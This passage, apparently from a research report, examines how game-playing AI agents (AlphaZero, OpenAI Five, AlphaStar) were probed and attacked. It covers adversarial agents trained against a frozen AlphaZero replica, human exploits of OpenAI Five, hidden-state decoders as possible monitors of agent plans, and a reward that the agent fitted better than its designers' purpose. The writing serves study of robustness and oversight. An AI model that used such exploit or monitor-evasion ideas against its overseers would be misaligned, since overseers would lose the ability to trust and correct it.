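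This was a single game, and nobody outside DeepMind could inspect AlphaGo's estimates. With query access, researchers could have submitted the position to AlphaGo, raised the probability of Lee's move by hand, and seen how many visits the search needed to find a good answer. They could then have looked for other positions where AlphaGo had the same weakness.

### An attack on a replica

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed a general way to search for weaknesses in game agents. Although they worked mostly at DeepMind, they trained their own replicas of AlphaZero for Go and chess instead of using the original. They then froze each replica's weights and trained an attacker to beat it. Freezing the replica makes it a fixed part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can learn its weaknesses by ordinary reinforcement learning.

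The attacker ran its own tree search, in which the replica's replies were drawn from the replica's policy output. The attack therefore required many queries but no access to the replica's internal computation. In the actual games, the replica used its full search. Finding a flaw can cost far less than training the agent that has it. Timbers and colleagues used 64 TPUs to play the games and 4 for learning, over one day, which would have cost about $10,600 at the 2018 rental price.

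The Go replica was strong enough that its network, without search, won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The attacker still learned to beat the replica at every amount of search the team tried, although learning took longer when the replica searched more. In the 2022 version of the work, the attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

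The attacker won because of a peculiarity in scoring. At the end of a human game, the players agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them. Most computer Go environments instead count every stone still on the board. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and when both sides passed, it had won under the computer rules, although human players would have given the win to AlphaZero.

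The replica's search failed in two ways. Its network gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly explored it until the very end. When the search reached a pass, the value output was 1.0, a confident prediction of a win. In one case further search brought the average down to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that the program still passed. Averaging did not help because the network made the same error throughout that part of the tree.

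The replica lost by the objective it had trained on, so the result is more than a dispute about rules. The original AlphaZero trained with a scoring system that also counts all stones on the board, and the replica followed its setup closely. Timbers and colleagues guess that such full boards occurred only at the start of self-play, when both sides played almost at random, and that the network later forgot how those games ended. This makes it a failure of knowledge, in which the replica passed because its estimate was wrong. Nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing some other goal.

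The chess results are harder to interpret. The attacker beat the replica as it was after 50,000 training steps, but not the versions from 100,000 steps or later. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game against these later versions and so had no reward to learn from. A different attack might have succeeded. The chess replica was also much weaker than the original AlphaZero and could not beat Stockfish above level 5. Researchers outside DeepMind later found a more convincing weakness in the open-source Go engine KataGo that did not depend on a quirk of scoring.

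### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero's network represents chess in terms that people would recognise. AlphaZero is a good subject for this because it was trained without human games. An image classifier may contain a human concept simply because people chose its training labels, but any human concept in AlphaZero must have come from the rules of chess and self-play.

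The team defined a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. Some are simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others come from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, which has separate scores for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team added 116 concepts of its own. It then ran the network on positions from 100,000 human games and trained probes to predict each concept from a single layer's activations.

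These were sparse linear probes, which could only add up weighted activations and were penalized for using many of them. A more powerful probe might have computed the concept itself, so its success would have revealed little about AlphaZero. For comparison, the team trained probes on the raw position, on an untrained network and on random labels. It repeated the process for all 20 layers and at many points in training to find where and when each concept appeared.

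The measure of success was r², which is 1 if the probe predicts a concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on after 64,000 training steps. Probes also did well on many narrower concepts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, but badly on some others, many of them about pawns. The poor results could mean that AlphaZero does not use these concepts, or that it stores them in a form a sparse linear probe cannot read.

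Most of the change happened early in training. Many concepts became much easier to predict at around 32,000 steps, out of a million, and popular opening moves gained ground rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to predict AlphaZero's evaluations first, while king safety and mobility mattered only later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, described a similar order after studying games between versions from different stages, before he saw these results. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. Later versions mainly improved at judging attacks on the king. The agreement between Kramnik's account and the probes makes it more likely that the probes found something relevant to play.

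#### Signs of planning

The study also found limited evidence that the network looks ahead without its tree search. Probes of later layers were better at predicting whether the opponent could checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network computes some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves.

More evidence came from the probes' mistakes. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the predicted score was much better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from including the outcome in its estimate. In the 2021 preprint, McGrath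 and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, so they did not choose it because it showed a clear pattern.

This gives some support to the idea that training on the search's choices teaches a network to look ahead. But looking one move ahead is much less than planning, and the evidence is a correlation. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, or a related feature that usually accompanies the concept. Testing this by changing the position is difficult, because changing one feature can change others. If a queen stands between its king and an attacking rook, for example, removing the possibility of capturing the queen may put the king in check. Researchers could instead change the activations directly, but McGrath and colleagues point out that this could put the network into a state it never normally enters and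 make its later computations meaningless.

#### Different runs, different preferences

DeepMind's access also let the team train AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights. Chess players consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening about equally good. One is the Berlin defence, in which Black brings out a knight, and the other is a small pawn move at the edge of the board. Four training runs gave the following probabilities:

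| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

All four runs had the same reward and training method, yet two ended with a strong preference for one move and two for the other. The difference does no harm here because both moves are good. But it shows, in a very clean setting, that a reward may leave some of an agent's behaviour to chance, which is a condition for goal misgeneralization. It is also a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a single network, which is all an outsider with one set of released weights would have.

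### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes of this kind can only find concepts that someone has already defined. In a study first posted in October 2023, Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, and then to teach them to people. This resembles the problem of overseeing a system that makes better choices than its overseers.

Schut and colleagues began by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search chose from a given position with lines it had examined and rejected. They then looked for a small set of weights on the network's activations that gave the chosen line a higher score at each step. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 1, 5) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 1) in the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the last activation separates the two lines, with scores of 5 and 1. The real layer had 16,384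 activations, and the weights had to separate the chosen line from several rejected lines over a whole sequence of positions. The researchers treated each such set of weights as a candidate concept.

Many candidate concepts were useless, for example because they applied to only one position. To filter them, the team took an early version of AlphaZero that, in positions illustrating the concept, rarely chose the same moves as the final version. They trained this "student" on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student in positions it has not seen, and help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

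A second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty test is less convincing than the first filter, because a pattern may be more common in AlphaZero's games without being unknown to people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective.

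In a later experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any label or explanation of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
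| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(Schut and colleagues print the last result as 7 of 15, but the improvement they report and the number of puzzles per concept both fit 16.) The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

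In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward to attack a knight, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. After studying this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

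Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final round. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for odd moves. A control group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the final test.

A larger gap for oversight is that the experiment did not test whether people could notice when AlphaZero was wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured how well people learned to predict the system. A version that mixed in some bad moves, supported by lines of play presented with equal confidence, would show whether the grandmasters had gained better judgement or just more trust in AlphaZero. Chess engines could supply the bad moves and confirm that they were bad.

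### Years after training

All this work came well after the systems' public debuts, too late to affect how DeepMind trained the original agents. The attack on the replica appeared in April 2020, more than two years after AlphaZero. The study of human concepts appeared in November 2021 and the grandmaster study in 2023.

McGrath and colleagues recovered some of what monitoring during training would have found, because they trained new copies and saved the network every 1,000 steps. Their results suggest that such monitoring would need to be frequent. The rapid change in opening play took about 35,000 steps, or 3.5% of the run, and examining only the finished network would not have shown how sudden it was.

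The studies also covered only some of the questions that full access would have allowed. None of them changed the winning condition to see whether the trained network kept playing for the old one. DeepMind had by then altered the rules of chess in a project with Kramnik, but it did so to try out new variants of the game. The concept study also did not intervene on activations to test whether the network used the concepts that the probes had detected. McGrath and colleagues mention that another group, working at the same time on an AlphaZero-style agent for the simpler board game Hex, studied both whether the network had concepts and how it used them.

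## OpenAI Five and what its makers found in its hidden state

OpenAI Five had no built-in search procedure to use during play, so any planning it did must have developed inside its network. OpenAI's researchers could look for such planning because they had the weights, a record of the training run and enough computing power to repeat it. They published a long technical paper and a shorter study of the network's memory. In April 2019 they invited the public to try to beat the agent.

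### The agent

Each side in Dota 2 controls five heroes, characters with different abilities. Three lanes lined with towers connect the two bases, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the enemy's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network with 159 million weights, one copy for each hero. Berner and colleagues had each copy act on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. Each time, the copy received about 16,000 values describing the visible game, taken from the game program instead of the screen. It then chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions on average, depending on the hero. Each copy made about 20,000 such choices in a 45-minute game.

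A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 4,096 units held 84% of the weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network, so part of its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. The numbers it carries forward are its hidden state, which let the agent use information it could no longer see, such as where an enemy stood before disappearing from view. The network computed its action probabilities and value estimate from the hidden state, so this was the natural place to look for a plan.

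The agent followed fixed rules written by programmers, rather than the network, when buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and controlling the courier that delivers purchases. OpenAI Five also used a search to pick heroes before the game, when the teams take turns choosing. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and those 17 allow 4,900,896 match-ups. Berner and colleagues computed the network's estimated chance of winning for each match-up, and a program then made the pick with the best worst-case result.

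The network learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. After a stretch of self-play, the program compares the outcome of each action with what the value estimate had predicted. The difference is the advantage, A. PPO then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over many actions:

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

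Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a hero attacked a tower when the policy gave that action a probability of 10%, and the result was better than predicted. Raising the probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until new games arrive. This stops one lucky batch of games from changing the policy too much. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months.

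### The reward that stood in for winning

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward at the start of the project and changed it little afterwards. These are some of its entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
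| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

The team penalized kills because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and they thought the total reward would otherwise be too high.

The program then adjusted these rewards in three ways. It subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. It also multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes grow stronger and collect far more reward late in a game. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3, much less than a win. The third adjustment, "team spirit", controlled how much of their reward the heroes shared. If one hero earned 6 points and the other four earned nothing, a team spirit of 0 gave that hero all 6, while a team spirit of 1 gave each hero 1.2. Team spirit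 started low, so that heroes could learn individual skills from a clear signal, and reached 1 by the end of training.

Why not reward only the win? The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, explains much of the difficulty. In its final form OpenAI Five multiplied a reward by 1 − 1/6300 for every step of delay. At 7.5 steps a second, this gives a planning horizon of

6,300 / 7.5 = 840 seconds = 14 minutes

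A reward 14 minutes away counts for about 37% of its full value. At the start of a 45-minute game, the final win counts for only about 4% of its 5 points, or 0.2 points. Rewards for gold and towers give the agent something to learn from much sooner.

In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning and extended the horizon to an hour. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. A player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, which surprised the team. It learned much more slowly than one with the usual reward and seemed weaker early in its games, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The extra rewards were therefore not essential for competent play, though nobody knows whether an agent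 could have reached championship level without them at a cost OpenAI could afford.

An accidental discovery during debugging shows more directly how the reward differed from the aim of winning. While investigating a failed modification, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the original. Its total reward was about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

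The reward table makes their explanation plausible. Once the opponents' rewards are subtracted, raising the win rate from 50% to 55% adds only 5 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.45 = 0.5 points per hero per game. A slight loss of gold could cancel that out. Changing the same numbers in random directions always made the agent worse, and the team could not explain why zero was special.

This is a small, well-measured example of a system that fits its reward better than it fits its designers' purpose. The mismatch did no harm, and only someone with access to the weights could have found it. Berner and colleagues left the trade-offs between reward schemes to future work.

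### A long horizon is not a plan

Berner and colleagues also tested whether a longer horizon helped by taking an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose as the horizon lengthened, with diminishing returns, up to 6 to 12 minutes, the longest they tried. They concluded that the agent could learn behaviour whose benefits come that much later.

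That finding is about training, and it leaves open what the network computes during a game. A rule of thumb such as "destroy towers when ahead" can help the team ten minutes later even if the network represents nothing beyond the next few seconds. When the training program calculated how to change the weights, it traced effects back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. Later events affected how the network learned to make earlier decisions through the value estimate, much as a win in tic-tac-toe gradually changes the values of earlier positions. Testing whether the trained network planned therefore called for a study of its hidden state.

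### Surgery on a trained network

The game, the inputs or the network changed in major ways more than twenty times during OpenAI Five's long training run. The team used a method it called "surgery" to transfer the old weights to a new network after such a change. The new network was meant to play exactly as well as the old one and then learn to use whatever had been added.

Suppose the team wants to add an input, such as the time until a neutral monster appears. A layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. The new table keeps the old weights and has zeros for the new input:

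new weights = [W 0]

The layer's output is the same as before, whatever the new input is. Later training can change the zero weights if the information proves useful. The team also added units inside the network, giving them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which again left the output unchanged.

Exact copying was not always possible. In August 2018 the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units. The new units fed back into the old ones, so large random weights would have disrupted play. Setting the weights to zero would have left all the new units identical and unable to learn different things. The team used small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill. When the game itself changed, the team often introduced the new rules in a few training games and gradually extended them to all.

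Surgery could not easily remove parts, so the network kept obsolete inputs, including the 128 numbers in the accidental experiment. An outsider with the final weights would have had a working agent with some odd features that only its training history could explain.

To check how much time and computing power surgery had saved, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch between May and July 2019, using the final version of the game and the network. Rerun took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's 770. The team roughly estimated that restarting training after each major surgery would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. But Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it, so OpenAI Five, with its reused weights, had levelled off at a lower skill. Rerun's horizon was only six minutes, so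 OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon was not necessary for that level of play.

Rerun shows that much of the original project's resources went into finding out what to build, and that a different training history can matter. An item called Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies, caused Rerun's skill to decline, which had not happened in the original run. The team guessed that the item made rewards more erratic and that the original agent had encountered it later in training. Rerun continued to improve once the team banned the item.

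### The price of a second run

Vanian (2019) reported in *Eye on A.I.* that OpenAI declined to say what the ten months of training cost. That April, an outsider estimated the cost at about $110,000 in a Reddit question-and-answer session opened by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI Five team. The commenter divided 800 petaflop/s-days of computation by the speed of one of Google's AI chips and multiplied the result by the chip's rental price. By the same method, Rerun would have cost about $21,000.

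Both figures are far too low. They are based on chips always running at full speed, and the petaflop/s-day totals include only the computation used to adjust the weights. Berner and colleagues estimate that this computation took roughly 30% of spending. Another 30% went on graphics processors that ran the network during self-play, 30% on ordinary processors that ran the game, and 10% on everything else.

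Rerun used 51,200 ordinary processors for about 55 days, or about 68 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of one cent per processor-hour, the processors alone would cost about $680,000. If they made up 30% of the bill, the total would be about $2.3 million. Even at half the assumed price, most academic groups could not have afforded a full retraining.

Berner and colleagues say that comparing even four variants at full scale was prohibitively expensive, so for most of their experiments they used batches of games an eighth the size of Rerun's and trained for about a week. Smaller runs like these could have answered some alignment questions. Jonathan Raiman, a member of the team, said in the Reddit session that a new agent became too strong for him after 24 hours of training, although that was on OpenAI's hardware.

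### The Arena as a test of robustness

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built an agent for one-on-one games of Dota 2. It beat several professionals, but ordinary players then found tricks that defeated it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* lists some of these tricks, including a pair of items that made a hero much faster than the agent at the start. Just before OpenAI Five's public event, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) expected the same to happen to it, arguing that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill.

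In OpenAI Five Arena, a four-day public challenge, OpenAI Five lost 42 of 7,257 competitive games, or about 1% of those that the humans did not abandon. The agent's weights were frozen throughout, while the players learned from one another by collecting its weaknesses on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. One team eventually won ten games, which were consecutive according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. If the team had had an independent 1% chance in each game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would have been 10⁻²⁰, so it had evidently found a method for beating the agent.

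The players' method was to avoid large battles, where OpenAI Five was strongest, and attack along separate lanes, a tactic known as split-pushing. They killed OpenAI Five's small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, before the creeps could reach the players' base. Creeps make it easier to damage buildings, so without them OpenAI Five struggled to finish its attacks. The players bought items that did extra damage to buildings and used invisibility to escape after attacking buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

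Other winners played similarly. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said in Vice's *We Will Win* that successful teams exploited every weakness, built up resources gradually and never gave the agent a fair fight. Some of the weaknesses were in the hand-written parts, and others had been seen before. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had noted the agent's trouble with invisibility in a match the previous August.

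After the event, Brockman said that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that defeats hand-written game programs, and that this gave OpenAI more confidence in the robustness of future systems. The evidence supports the claim about easy exploits, since only 115 players were on a winning team in the competitive games and their average rating was very high. It gives weaker support to the wider conclusion about robustness, because the Arena lasted four days and human teams can play only a few games a day, whereas an attacking program could have played around the clock and learned from each result. A win rate averaged over thousands of mostly casual challengers is also weak evidence of how the system would do against the best attack, and the team with ten wins had found at least the beginnings of such an attack.

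#### Ignorance or a misplaced goal

The agent may have left its Ancient exposed because it was pursuing other things its reward counted, such as kills and gold, even when that made it more likely to lose. This would be an example of the alignment problem. Or it may not have recognised the danger, because it trained against copies of itself that preferred to fight as a group. Missing information could produce similar mistakes. In the Reddit session, a player pointed out that the agent could not see the area covered by certain spells, so heroes walked into these areas and left only after taking damage. A member of the OpenAI team agreed that the inputs had gaps.

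The network also estimated its chance of winning throughout the game, which could have helped OpenAI tell these explanations apart. If the estimate stayed high while the humans approached the Ancient, the agent had misjudged the position. If it fell sharply and the heroes kept collecting gold when they could have returned, something other than winning was probably guiding them.

The estimate was informative in at least one earlier defeat. In August 2018 the agent lost a game in which a live audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. Members of the team said in April 2019 that they would watch the Arena defeats for anything unusual, but the paper by Berner and colleagues does not analyse the 42 losses.

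The Arena also had a cooperative mode, in which people played alongside the agent in more than 34,000 games. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, and its developers were surprised at how well it adapted to humans. This was a different test of how the agent behaved in new situations, but one developer said at the time that they had not yet studied how its play changed.

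### Predicting the future from the hidden state

OpenAI could examine the agent's internal computation as well as its behavior in the Arena. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to predict later events in the game from the LSTM's hidden state. A decoder is a kind of probe, and it relies on the assumption that if the agent is planning to attack a tower, its memory should contain signs of the attack before it happens.

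Some decoders predicted whether a hero would reach a given place on the map or help destroy a particular enemy building. Others predicted whether the enemy would destroy one of the agent's buildings. Decoders also predicted future gold, kills and deaths, how rich a hero would be compared with its teammates, and the chance of winning.

Training them was awkward because OpenAI Five's games arrived in slices of 34 seconds, so the event to be predicted often lay outside the slice. Raiman and colleagues solved this by giving each moment t a label y that depends on the next moment's label:

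y(t) = max(γ × y(t+1), x(t))

Here x is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before the event, about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away, and about 0.61 when it is 60 seconds away. At the end of a slice, the decoder's own prediction replaces the missing next label. If that prediction is 0.5, the label 30 seconds earlier is 0.5 × 0.78 ≈ 0.39. This lets information about distant events spread backwards from slice to slice, as it does in the agent's own value estimate.

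The team tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games to turn their outputs into yes-or-no predictions. It measured recall (the share of real events that the decoder predicted) and the F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. It repeated the test with versions of the agent from different stages of training.

Predictions of the agent's own attacks on buildings peaked after about 10,000 versions, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end, at 56,000 versions. Decoders that read the memory of a more experienced agent could also predict events correctly further in advance. Raiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

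They illustrated this with the two games against the world champions, OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to complete it. By then the decoders also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy's base until an enemy hero came to defend it. The decoders were sometimes wrong. In one sequence, the predicted chance of a hero's death rose as enemies closed in, but the hero narrowly escaped.

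The researchers also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the network represents each item, ability and action. They chose pairs that Dota 2 players would consider similar and measured how closely their embeddings pointed in the same direction. At the start of training, these pairs were no more alike than any others. They were noticeably more similar after about 5,000 steps, and their similarity levelled off at around 30,000 steps. The average over all pairs stayed near 0.03, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The network had therefore learned some of the game's structure from play alone, but this has little bearing on whether the agent planned.

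### Forecasts are not necessarily plans

The decoders showed that the hidden state contained information about the future, but this information may not have been a plan. The hidden state also reflects the current position, including where the heroes are and which towers are damaged. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a weak tower can predict the attack without knowing their intentions.

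Raiman and colleagues do not report training the same kind of decoder on the visible state of the game alone, which would have been a simple and useful comparison. If such a decoder had predicted attacks just as early, the hidden state would have added nothing that a good observer could not see. Their decoders were also multi-layer networks, which can do some of the forecasting themselves. The researchers who later studied AlphaZero's chess concepts used much simpler probes to reduce this risk.

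The predictions of enemy attacks are another reason for caution. In self-play, each enemy hero ran its own copy of the network with its own hidden state, so the defending agent was not planning those attacks. The decoders still predicted them from the defending side's hidden states, and their predictions improved as training continued. A decoder can therefore succeed when the agent only expects an event and is not planning it. Similarly, when a defender arrived during the attack in the second OG game, the agent may have changed its plan, or the network may have revised a forecast of what the agent was likely to do.

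Even if the hidden state contains a real plan, that plan might not cause the behaviour. The network could store information about a coming attack but choose each movement from the visible position alone. To test this, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and see what the hero does. Raiman and colleagues reported no interventions of this kind, though they had the access to run them.

Several tests would have been possible. The team could have altered a hero's hidden state until the decoder indicated a different tower, and checked whether the hero went there. It could also have replaced the hidden state partway through an attack with one from another game in which the heroes stood in similar places. If the attack continued, the network was probably working out its actions from what it could see. If the hero changed course and stayed on the new one, the stored information was affecting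 its actions. The team would also have needed a control with equally large random changes, because almost any disturbance might make the agent play badly. Researchers later ran causal tests of look-ahead on open chess networks.

Training a decoder can change the network it reads, creating the information that the decoder then finds. Berner and colleagues prevented this for nearly all of their decoders, which strengthens the study because the hidden state contained the information without those decoders' influence. The exception was the decoder that estimated the chance of winning, which affected the agent's training very slightly.

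Raiman had acknowledged in the Reddit session that long-term planning was hard to separate from other aspects of play. The paper goes further and describes the emergence of goals in the agent, but its results support a more modest conclusion, that the network's memory contained useful information about events up to 90 seconds ahead. A monitor that warns of an attack a minute in advance could still be valuable for oversight, whether it detects an intention or a forecast, but it would also have to work when the agent's visible behaviour is misleading, and nobody tested the decoders on feints.

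### What outsiders could have done with replays

OpenAI published replays of the games against OG and videos showing the decoders' predictions on a map. During the Arena, the team said it planned to post replay files from those games too. A replay records what each hero did and what happened, so outsiders with a large collection could have run the missing comparison by training a model to predict attacks from the visible game and measuring how far ahead it could predict them. They could also have compared its predictions with OpenAI's in the two OG games.

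Replays of the 42 defeats would also have let researchers check whether certain situations recurred, such as an invisible hero near an undefended building. With enough examples, they could have estimated how often the agent chose gold over defence when its base was in danger. But replays contain only the situations that came up, so they can't show what the agent would have done if a tower had been healthy or an enemy visible. They also don't record the hidden state. With replays alone, researchers could have found patterns in the agent's behaviour but not their causes.

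Releasing the weights would have removed most of these limits, and neither their size nor the cost of running them was a serious obstacle. At four bytes each, the 159 million weights fit in a file of about 640 megabytes. A university group could have afforded to run the agent, since the team said in the Reddit session that 32 virtual processor cores, or about 16 physical ones, were enough for both the agent and the game.

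Maintenance was a better reason for closing the public service, because each update to Dota 2 changed the game and OpenAI Five would have needed more training to keep up. Researchers, however, could have worked with an old version of the game. A team member said this was possible but inconvenient for the general public. Players asked for the code and the trained model, and one suggested that volunteers could run the servers. OpenAI had published a description of the network's architecture in August 2018, and the later paper gave the reward table and training settings, but OpenAI appears never to have released the weights.

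OpenAI retired the agent from competition in April 2019 and said it would keep using Dota 2 for research. The team's published experiments on the finished agent were mostly about how to train such systems efficiently. Outsiders who wanted to study such an agent had to train a new one from the paper, which would likely cost millions of dollars and take a lot of engineering to connect the agent to the game.

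## AlphaStar and the StarCraft II research tools

Outside researchers had more resources for studying StarCraft II agents than Dota 2 agents. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, released research tools and millions of human games. Another company later released a trained agent, but DeepMind did not release AlphaStar itself. AlphaStar's training also used some agents solely to expose the weaknesses of others, a method DeepMind considered relevant to AI safety.

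### Learning from human games

A StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training a network for each race. The networks learned to predict human players' actions, first in 971,000 recorded games and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone made the agents better than 84% of ranked players.

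The team then trained AlphaStar with reinforcement learning, using an undiscounted reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar received no reward for gathering resources or killing enemies. A single reward after thousands of actions gives an agent little guidance, so the team used the human games again. It penalized the agents for drifting away from the imitation policy, and in some training games it also rewarded them for following the opening and choice of units from a human game.

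This help was essential. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human data scored 149 on an internal rating scale, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent and 1,540 for agents that used all the human data. Because AlphaStar learned from both imitation and reward, its behaviour is harder to interpret as evidence of goals. If it feints at one base and attacks another, it may have learned that feints win games, or it may be copying people who feint.

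### Why the league needed exploiters

StarCraft II strategies can form a cycle in which each beats the next. Suppose Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which cannot shoot flying units. An agent that trains only against its newest copy could cycle through these strategies indefinitely.

Playing all past versions equally often stops the cycling between strategies but can leave a serious weakness in place. If an agent wins 90% of its games against 99 past opponents and always loses to the hundredth, it still wins 89.1% of its games overall. Fixing the weakness would add at most one percentage point, yet a person who discovered the winning strategy could use it in every game.

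Vinyals and colleagues therefore made each main agent, the kind that they intended to play against people, meet difficult opponents more often. They chose opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%. Half of a main agent's training games followed this rule. Another 35% were against the current main agents, and the remaining 15% were mostly against past opponents that still gave it trouble.

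The rule helps only if some opponent has already found the weakness. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents by training only against them, and did not need to play well against any other opponent. Researchers call this kind of agent an adversarial policy. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy to look for another weakness. League exploiters trained against all past players and looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

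In experiments with one race on one map, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A good overall rating can hide a weakness against particular opponents. Plain self-play produced a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing it with harder past opponents, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

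The full league contained about 3 million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. This is partly because exploiters outnumbered main agents, but the main agents also beat their own older versions consistently.

### The scale of the training

The league trained 12 agents at a time: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 frozen players.

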